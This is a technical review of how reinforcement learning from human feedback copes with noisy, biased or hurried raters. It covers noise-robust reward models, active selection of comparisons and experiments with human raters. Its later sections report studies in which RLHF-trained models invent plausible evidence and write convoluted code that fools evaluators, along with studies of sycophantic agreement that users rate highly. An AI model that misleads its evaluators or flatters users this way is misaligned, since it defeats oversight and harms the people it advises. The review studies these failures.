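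A reward model that filters its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly predicts that raters prefer long answers, it discards the choices that would have corrected it. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk with Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model ranks the comparisons by the probability it assigns to the recorded choice and passes the highest-ranked ones to the other model, which trains only on those. Each model passes on a share equal to one minus the developer's estimate of the label error rate. The method also orders the comparisons from easy to hard, so that the two models progress at a similar pace.

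They tested it with Llama3-3B on three preference datasets, reversing 0%, 20% or 40% of the choices at random. With 40% reversed, average accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 63.4% for ordinary training. At that error rate, accuracy rose most for reward models trained on HH-RLHF and tested on a separate benchmark, from 64.4% to 74.4%. But the gain on the same test was even larger with no choices reversed, from 66.5% to 77.6%, so much of the benefit does not depend on the added reversals. The method may be removing errors already in HH-RLHF, or models may learn better from a dataset with fewer difficult pairs.

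The filter also improved policies trained with DPO. With 40% of choices reversed, GPT-4 preferred the filtered policy's answers to reference answers on 80% of requests for help, compared with 70% for plain DPO and 75% for robust DPO. On summarisation, the figures were 43% with the filter and 29% for both plain and robust DPO.

Like an ensemble of reward models, the pair can't detect a bias that all raters share, and filtering can make it worse. Suppose a batch contains 100 clicks on answers to false claims like the dog-treat seller's, 60 for the answer that agrees and 40 for the one that corrects. Both models learn to assign agreement a higher probability. If the developer assumes a 40% error rate, each model passes along only the 60 most probable clicks, which all favour agreement. Training on all 100 clicks at β = 1 would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 39%. After filtering, the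 clicks are unanimous, so the reward gap can grow without limit.

### Softer filters

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every click. They let the model add an offset to the reward gap of each click, with a penalty for doing so, so that it can account for a few odd clicks without changing the reward itself. In effect, this limits how much any single click can influence the model.

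They tried the method on three simulated robots, with three kinds of error at three levels each. It had a higher average return than the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 cases, though often by less than the variation between runs. Both methods did badly when the simulated rater misjudged a large share of the clearest pairs. According to the accompanying proof, the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned from clean data, but only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This condition fails for any constant error rate, even 1%.

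Other methods compare a label with its surroundings. SelectiveRM, by Pan and colleagues, compares labels on texts with similar meanings. It matches the model's predictions to the dataset but leaves a fixed share unmatched, which excludes labels that conflict with those on similar texts. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, weight individual tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes, because a rejected answer may still contain sound steps. They simulate random flips and mistakes on close pairs, both of which are scattered errors.

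### Estimating each rater's reliability

If a dataset records who made each choice, developers can learn which raters to trust. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with expectation–maximisation, a technique for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. The method alternates between using each rater's estimated reliability to infer which answers were better and using those inferences to update the reliability estimates.

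Each rater k starts with an assumed reliability η_k, the probability that their recorded choice is the correct one. In the expectation step, the method takes the policy's current probability p that the chosen answer really is better, and calculates how likely the click is to be correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

Suppose the policy gives the chosen answer only a 20% chance of being better. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69, and the method still treats the rater's choice as probably correct. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27, and the method treats the other answer as probably better.

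In the maximisation step, the policy trains on both the recorded choice, with weight w, and its reverse, with weight 1 − w. This resembles label smoothing with a separate amount for each click. The method then sets each rater's reliability to the average w of their clicks and repeats the cycle. With a single rater, it maximises the likelihood that Wang and colleagues use, but also estimates the error rate.

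Cao and colleagues proved that their estimates of rater reliability converge to the true values if the policy already predicts true preferences perfectly. In a check with a small Qwen model, they treated GPT-4o's choices as correct and added increasing noise to one of two simulated raters. The estimates closely followed the decline in that rater's reliability.

The main tests used data without added errors. One dataset, MultiPref, identifies 227 human raters. Training on it with the method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge, from 39.3% to 44.4%, and Mistral-7B's from 26.4% to 28.8%. Two other datasets, based on UltraFeedback prompts, don't identify raters, so the method treated all choices as coming from one person. It still improved results with all four training losses tested, although plain label smoothing did better on three of the 16 scores.

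The size of the gain depends on the settings. Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 28.5% with plain DPO and 35.5% with an initial reliability of 0.9 and one particular speed of updating. Changing either setting gave win rates between 30.1% and 33.4%.

The method judges raters' reliability by their agreement with a model that has learned from everyone else, so it can rate the best-informed person as unreliable. Suppose ten raters see only plans like the dog-treat seller's. Nine miss the postage and choose flattery, while the tenth does the sum and chooses criticism. All start with a reliability of 0.9, and the model initially gives flattery a 90% chance of being better. If the model fits the weighted clicks fully in each cycle, the tenth rater's reliability falls to 0.5, then 0.06, and then below 0.001. By that point, the method counts the tenth rater's correct click as another vote for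 flattery.

### Error rates that depend on the item

Raters probably make more mistakes on long, similar or confusing answers, so Xu and colleagues estimate a separate error rate for each comparison. A small logistic model predicts this rate from the lengths of the two answers, how well the policy predicts their text, and the gap between the policy's implied rewards for them. They use this rate in the usual likelihood that allows for flipped clicks. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the error model and the policy.

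The estimated error rate changes how strongly each click updates the policy. If the policy gives both answers an equal chance of being better, a click with an estimated error rate of 10% has 80% of its normal effect. At 50% the click has no effect, and at 90% it has 80% of its normal effect in the opposite direction.

To test the method, they simulated errors with another logistic model that used the same kind of features, then reversed every comparison it scored above a cut-off. With 40% of the UltraFeedback choices reversed, Llama-3.1-8B beat its starting model 68.5% of the time when trained with the method and 56.1% with plain DPO. On HH_Golden, a dataset where good and bad answers differ sharply, a smaller model won 78.6% of the time with the method and 26.9% with plain DPO.

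These conditions favour the method, because the errors followed a pattern that a logistic model can represent and the method fitted a logistic model to find them. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving the error model only the length of the answers, but real mistakes may not follow such a formula. For example, a rater's failure to work out the postage has little to do with how long the answers are. Without added errors, the method raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was about the same as DPO's (66.9% compared with 67.0%).

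### A few trusted labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supplements the clicks with a small set of trusted labels, which made up 5% of the training data in the experiments. The method uses single answers labelled good or bad, such as by a user's thumbs-up, rather than comparisons between answers.

A small network estimates two error rates for each item: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. With labels written as r = 1 for good and r = 0 for bad, the corrected label is

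$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

If μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, a good label becomes 1.29 and a bad one becomes −0.14. A truly good answer gets 1.29 with probability 0.8 and −0.14 with probability 0.2, so its label averages 1.

The network then learns the error rates by comparing the corrected labels with the trusted ones. It does this with optimal transport, which matches the items in one set to those in another with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between two items is small if their texts have similar meanings and their labels agree. The network adjusts its error rates to minimise the total mismatch. Finally, the reward model trains on all the noisy labels with a corrected loss, which works like robust DPO's but uses each item's own error rates.

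The simulated errors again varied by item. The table shows R², the share of the variation in correct labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means that always predicting the average label would have been more accurate.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SelectiveRM, without trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
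| TrainRef, the best earlier method with trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all items | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

SelectiveRM did about as well without trusted labels as TrainRef did with them, so trusted labels alone did not determine how well a method worked. Estimating the error rate for each item mattered more. The improvement carried over to policies trained for safety. Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 79% of a set of adversarial requests when trained on CleanRM's rewards, compared with 73% for SelectiveRM and 67% for ordinary training.

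Of the methods described here, CleanRM is the best suited to detecting a bias that raters share, because trusted labels from accountants would contradict labels that favour flattering answers. The experiments didn't test this, because the researchers corrupted some of the original labels and treated the rest as trusted, so any bias in the original data counted as correct.

### How the gains compare with corrected losses

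Three of these papers compare their method with label smoothing and robust DPO's correction on the same data. The figures are percentages, and higher is better. RE-PO's win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 and adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Model | Errors added | Measure | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Robust DPO's correction | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Reward Modeling | Llama3-3B | None | Accuracy | 72.4 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 76.9 |
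| Collaborative Reward Modeling | Llama3-3B | 40%, random | Accuracy | 63.4 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 68.2 |
| RE-PO | Mistral-7B | None | Win rate | 28.5 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 35.5 |
| RE-PO | Llama-3-8B | None | Win rate | 40.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 44.1 |
| Item-level error rates | Pythia-1B | None | Win rate | 67.0 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Item-level error rates | Llama-3.1-8B | 40%, by item | Win rate | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 68.5 |

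In these rows, neither correction beats the ordinary loss by more than two points, and both often do worse. There are two theoretical reasons for this. Random flips mostly preserve the order of answers, so a correction that restores the size of the gaps does little for accuracy. At a 40% flip rate, the correction also makes the effect of individual clicks very erratic. Correction can still help a lot in some cases. On HH_Golden with 40% of choices reversed, robust DPO had a win rate of 54%, compared with 27% for plain DPO.

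The people who proposed each new method also ran the comparison, and they tested different kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues added only random flips. Xu and colleagues and the CleanRM paper simulated errors that vary by item. RE-PO's benchmark gains came entirely from existing data, including the choices of real people who disagreed with each other.

Tests on existing data are more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody knows which of the original labels are wrong. A better score therefore doesn't show that a method found the mistakes. The method may instead have made training change the model less, or removed pairs on which people legitimately differ. And if the AI judge scores responses as most raters would, discarding minority choices will look like an improvement.

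### Which pairs are worth asking about

Even a dataset without mistakes contains many comparisons that teach the model little. Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. With n independent observations, each with Fisher information I, the variance of the best estimate is about 1/(nI).

Suppose the unknown number is the weight v that raters give to each cost an answer works out, and that two answers differ by x costs and in nothing else. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the more thorough answer wins with probability p = σ(vx), and the information in one choice is

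$$I = x^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

A larger difference between the two answers makes the effect of v easier to see, but it also makes the outcome more predictable and so less informative. If v is 0.8, a pair that differs by one cost carries 0.21 units of information, compared with 0.69 for a difference of three and 0.11 for a difference of eight. The most informative pair is one that the thorough answer wins about 92% of the time, and an even contest between two nearly identical answers is much less informative.

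If misclicks flip 30% of the choices at random, the best difference shrinks to about two costs, and that comparison carries only 0.05 units. A rule that ignores misclicks would therefore choose pairs that are too lopsided.

With many features, the information becomes a matrix. A common rule picks the set of pairs whose matrices have the sum with the largest determinant, which favours pairs that differ in ways earlier pairs did not. Yunyi Shen, Hao Sun and Jean-François Ton applied this rule to reward models in 2025, using the last layer of a language model as the features. The rule requires a rough estimate of the reward, so in practice developers collect choices in rounds and update the estimate between rounds.

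### Why an erratic rater can reveal more

The same formula helps explain why *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Peter Barnett and colleagues, 2023) found that questioning comparatively irrational teachers is often more informative. The teachers follow the Bradley–Terry model but differ in how consistently they choose the better option. A teacher with consistency b chooses the better option with probability p = σ(bΔ), where Δ is the reward gap, and each choice carries b²p(1 − p) units of information about Δ.

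When two answers differ by four points, a consistent rater (b = 2) almost never picks the worse one, so their choices, like any error-free choices, give almost no information about the size of the gap. An erratic rater (b = 0.6) picks the worse answer 8% of the time, and each of their choices gives about 20 times as much information about the gap as the consistent rater's. For a gap of half a point, the consistent rater's choices give nine times as much information as the erratic rater's. A developer with both kinds of rater could therefore give the close pairs to the consistent raters and the clear pairs to the erratic ones.

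This works only if the developer knows each rater's b and if mistakes become rarer as the gap widens.

### Efficient exploration

The largest reported reduction in the number of human choices needed comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model using four algorithms that differ in when they learn and which pairs they select for comparison.

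| Algorithm | Source of the answers | When the models learn | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Once, after all choices are in | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | Most recently trained policy | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | After every 64 choices | Random two of 16 answers |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | After every 64 choices | The two of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

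Offline RLHF collects choices only between answers from the starting model, so its reward model must extrapolate to the better answers the policy later learns to write. The online algorithms keep collecting choices between answers from the current policy.

To choose pairs, information-directed exploration needs a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues add 100 small networks to the ordinary reward model, all taking the same internal representation of the text as input. Each has a part with fixed random weights and a part trained on the same choices as the main model. Where there are plenty of choices, the trained parts learn to cancel out the random ones and the 100 predictions agree, but where there are few, the random parts still affect the predictions, which spread out. The networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

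For each request, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm calculates how much the 100 networks' predicted choice probabilities vary for each pair, and shows the rater the pair with the greatest variance. This distinguishes uncertainty in the model from randomness in the raters' choices. If all 100 networks predict a 60:40 split, the next choice is hard to predict but would add little information. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, a single choice helps to show which half is right. One request was to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The algorithm skipped the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and asked the rater to compare "positive" with "Neutral."

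The policy then learns from pairs of answers. If the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of winning, that answer gets a signal of +0.2, its margin over one half, and its rival gets −0.2. Earlier online algorithms that trained this way improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A constant of 0.05 would change the two signals above to +0.25 and −0.15. The collapse probably happened because making one answer less probable makes other text more probable, including text that nobody has judged. The nudge keeps more of the probability on answers that the model writes.

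Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000, a reduction of more than tenfold. The requests covered writing, programming, mathematics and other topics, and the test used 1,000 requests held out from training. Earlier work on choosing pairs had reported twofold to fivefold reductions on narrower sets of requests. Online methods that update the policy directly from choices, without a reward model, were not competitive.

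The abstract also gives a much larger figure, a thousandfold saving at one million choices, which is an extrapolation. Training used at most 200,000 choices. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\text{win rate} = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the results of each algorithm, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants, and read off where the curves reach the same win rate. For offline RLHF, this meant extending the curve from 200,000 choices to a billion. Taken together, the tenfold and thousandfold figures imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the efficient algorithm. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold. The curve also assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison if they had enough data.

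This experiment simulated raters with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with no errors from fatigue, misread requests or misclicks, and its preferences were the same for every request.

Real mistakes could reduce the saving. Cheng and colleagues compared PEBBLE, the algorithm that RIME builds on, with three later versions designed to learn more from each choice. On two-legged walking, PEBBLE's return averaged 692 over five rates of random error, while the later versions averaged 584, 537 and 211. Some of them matched or beat PEBBLE when errors were rare but failed as errors became more common. An algorithm that relies heavily on a few choices has fewer correct ones to offset each mistake.

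### Learning a shared bias faster

An algorithm that learns raters' preferences from a tenth of the choices should also learn their shared biases from fewer choices. Suppose 60% of raters favour answers that agree with a false belief. At first the 100 networks' predictions for such pairs differ, so the algorithm selects these pairs for rating. Once every network predicts 60:40, the variance is close to zero and the algorithm stops selecting them. It has measured the bias accurately, but the low variance gives no sign that the raters are wrong.

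The Google DeepMind experiment can't show how fast this happens, because the same simulator made the choices and scored the results. If the human feedback behind the simulator favoured flattery, a policy that learned to flatter would have earned a higher win rate, and some of the tenfold saving could have come from learning such tastes sooner. A direct test would add a known bias to the simulated choices and track the policy's scores from both the biased simulator and an unbiased reference reward as the choices accumulate. In a related experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to manipulate simulated users within a few rounds, even without choosing its questions.

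The KL penalty in all four algorithms also gives less protection than the usual one, because it keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent versions instead of the starting model. In the standard formula with β = 1, a 60:40 preference for agreement raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 39%, and the penalty then keeps it there. If the new policy becomes the reference model and training repeats, the odds of agreement rise by another 50%. After ten steps in total, the policy agrees 96% of the time, the same rate as with a fixed reference model and β = 0.1.

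Developers could spend the saving on better judgements. If a quick choice costs one dollar, the money for 200,000 of them would pay for 20,000 choices at ten dollars each, which might give raters enough time to work out the postage.

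## Experiments with human raters

Unlike simulations, experiments with human raters often have no true answer to check against. The experiment that started the modern work avoided this problem by having people teach tasks that already had a score.

### A few hours of human time

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the score. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds. They took three to five seconds per pair, and could also declare a tie or skip the pair. The reward model and the policy learned at the same time, so later clips showed behaviour learned from earlier choices. The researchers used the true score only to measure the result and to build a simulated rater for comparison.

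On eight robot tasks, robots trained on 700 choices performed nearly as well as those trained on the score itself. Human choices were between half and fully as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task. On seven Atari games, people made 5,500 choices per game. These mostly worked as well as the same number of simulated choices or slightly worse, and often about as well as a simulated dataset 40% smaller. On close pairs, randomly flipping 11% of choices would have the same effect as that 40% reduction. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that contractors differed from one another and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the choices on a few kinds of clip. To allow for mistakes, they built the reward model on the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a 5% flip rate.

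Training on human preferences sometimes worked better than training on the score. Contractors training a four-legged robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than the score's own bonus for uprightness. In Enduro, a driving game, a program that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. Raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their choices beat one trained by the same method on the score. In Qbert, however, the policy trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

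Christiano and colleagues made the raters' job easier by removing the penalty for forceful movements from the original robot scores, because nobody can see force in a video. On the robot tasks, the raters could therefore see more or less everything that counted towards the score.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no score. With 900 choices, made in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. People can judge results like this only by watching the robot, which is easy with a backflip. Each result with human choices comes from a single training run. The researchers themselves supplied the choices for the new behaviours and for two of the eight robot tasks.

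In a further test with simulated choices, the reward model learned only part of the true reward when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, some policies then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

### From robots to written answers

Five years later, OpenAI applied the same idea to many kinds of written requests. About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, helped turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each request, and OpenAI trained the reward model on the resulting 6 to 36 comparisons per request.

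Contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If they shared the same preferences and disagreed only because of independent errors, each would err about 16% of the time. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, random errors at that rate did only modest harm. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons and preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the first group did. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. The policy had therefore learned more than the quirks of a few individuals, though a taste common to both groups would also produce these figures.

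In the best-known result, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions and InstructGPT had also learned from the example answers. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3 and 71% with GPT-3 given a few worked examples first. The best measure of what the rankings added is its 73% win rate against a model of the same size that had learned only from example answers.

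These win rates measure people's opinions of text, but some of the other tests measured factual accuracy more directly. On tasks such as summarising a document, where a contractor can check that the answer contains nothing that isn't in the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most InstructGPT models also improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT could accept a question's false premise, which is the dog-treat seller's problem.

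Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. They instead had contractors mark what the answer itself contained, such as violent content or insults to a protected group.

Much later work builds on these two experiments. Chatbot developers adopted InstructGPT's training method, and DPO later simplified it. Robot-learning algorithms such as PEBBLE and RIME kept Christiano and colleagues' cycle of acting, asking and refitting. Google DeepMind's information-directed exploration developed their idea of asking about pairs on which several reward models disagree, although the 2017 version of that rule did worse than choosing pairs at random on some tasks. Most research on robots since then has replaced human raters with simulated ones, which raises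 the question of how well a program can stand in for people.

### When a program can stand in for people

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated two-legged robot learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority choice became the label. In all, 2,033 people took part. For comparison, a program labelled pairs by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps and received ten rounds of 100 labels, the last at step 190,000. The table gives each policy's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward.

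| Stage of training | Source of the choices | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of labels | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round of labels | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The program was a good substitute for human raters while the labels were still coming in, but it led to a better final result than they did. A researcher who compared algorithms using only this program could wrongly expect a human-taught robot to stand almost perfectly.

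In the first round, people and the program judged the same clips of nearly random movement, and the human labels produced better policies. After brief training, policies based on human labels reached 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 on the three tasks, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for the program's labels. For running, the two sets of labels matched on only 58% of pairs, yet the resulting policies were almost equally good. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people did better because they could declare ties, whereas the program always picked a winner, even when one clip was hardly better than the other.

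They attribute the later shortfall to the difficulty of judging clips once the robot is close to the desired behaviour. That may be part of the explanation, but raters who struggle to tell clips apart should agree less, and their agreement rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Ties also became somewhat rarer. The raters may instead have agreed on a standard that differs from the true reward. For instance, the robot that people taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at times.

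The same experiment tested a popular way of cleaning data by keeping only the pairs raters agree on. After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100.

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

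Choosing the pairs with the highest agreement was worse than choosing at random on two tasks, and on the third the difference was within the variation between runs. A likely reason is that taking the majority of 50 votes had already removed most random errors, leaving little noise to filter out. The filter instead removed close pairs, which help a reward model estimate how large a difference is. With one vote per pair, more random errors would remain, so filtering could still be worthwhile. The test was also small, with only 173 usable pairs, so the highest-agreement and lowest-agreement groups had 27 pairs in common.

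### Changing how people judge

If people judge by a different standard from the one the algorithm assumes, developers can change the algorithm or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the latter in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their raters watched a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

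Someone comparing two short driving clips could count the points earned in each, as the usual Bradley–Terry model assumes. They could also judge which vehicle made better decisions, a standard called regret, which measures how far a path falls short of the best one. If the clips end before the vehicle reaches its destination, a detour for a coin can earn more points than driving straight there, even though driving straight is the better decision.

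The researchers taught all the raters the scoring rules and then tried three ways of moving their choices towards either points or regret. They showed each path's points or regret on the screen, trained raters to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the other asked which path reflected better decision-making.

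| Intervention | Standard encouraged | Raters (intervention/control) | Did choices move towards the standard? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information on screen | Points | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Information on screen | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10/10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
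| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Points | 9/9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Here, one learned reward counts as better than another if it led to near-optimal driving more often. On-screen information worked for both standards, but it requires the true reward, so it is a test of principle rather than a practical method. Training is practical, but it tired people out when they had to learn to calculate regret and then learn a second game. Rewording the question takes almost no effort and had the weakest effect on choices. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards a standard it was not meant to encourage.

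In one of the failures, people trained to count points did so faithfully, yet the reward learned from their choices produced good driving less often than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of choices made by counting points. In an example of such ambiguity from Knox and colleagues, comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant reward per step. Getting raters to follow the assumed model more closely can't supply information that would be missing even from choices that fit the model perfectly.

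These results are tentative because most groups had only nine or ten people. The researchers also assessed the improvement in learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test. The raters had the unusual advantage of knowing the exact rules of the game and seeing each path in full, so they could apply whichever standard they were given.

### When answers become more convincing but not more correct

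*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks that are much harder for people to check. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a hard puzzle. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

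The researchers knew the right answers because several people had settled the reading questions without a time limit, and each puzzle came with about 34 tests. They compared people's judgements of each model's outputs before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they trained two policies, one on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one on a reward learned from votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

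| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs people judged correct, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct hardly changed. People judging the first policy did worse than chance, since guessing between two possible answers would be wrong half the time. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which rules out harder questions as the explanation.

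Training changed how the models argued for their answers and how they wrote programs. In the reading task, both versions invented evidence for wrong answers, but the earlier model often contradicted itself or produced quotations that made no sense. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was plausible. Programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on running a few simple tests. Some faulty programs passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58%, but only the earlier model's program failed the student's first test.

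Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the individual evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. Nor can reduced effort, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers used the same training method to reward correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

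Three minutes is too short to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, which has nearly 4,000 words and would require several times the normal reading speed. People were already wrong 43% of the time before RLHF, which is not far from guessing, and they would surely have done better with an hour per question. But developers seldom pay for an hour, and Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced ratings often come from people who spend about a minute. Giving people more time also doesn't guarantee a good reward. The people whose judgements supplied the task-specific reward had no time limit, and the policy trained on it raised the error rate the most.

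The programming result has a different weakness because its reward used no human judgements. There were too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule after seeing that students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the 0.63 between human raters. The rule approximates a hurried rater reasonably well, but the reading task is better evidence about human feedback. Both policies had seven billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

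Developers' spot checks could miss the problem, since they also rely on human judgment. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its work, but it did little better than chance on these models.

### Preferring the adviser who agrees

Personal advice is harder to check than a program because it seldom has a known correct answer, and the rater is often the person the advice is about. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised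 what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an assistant that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the advice |
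|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the endorsing assistant more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Neither the reply's tone nor the belief that a person had written it affected how they judged the conflict. Participants often called the endorsing assistant "objective" or "fair", and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

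Nobody trained a model on these ratings, so the experiments measure a bias in the feedback and not its effect on a policy. That effect can be roughly estimated. The margin of error in the third experiment implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they were normally distributed, a random rating of the endorsing assistant would be higher than one of the critical assistant about 59% of the time, close to the 60:40 split in the dog-treat seller's example. If the model initially agreed 30% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would agree about 94% of the time. This estimate treats separate ratings as comparisons, and real training stops short of the optimum, but it suggests that a half-point difference in ratings is large enough to matter.

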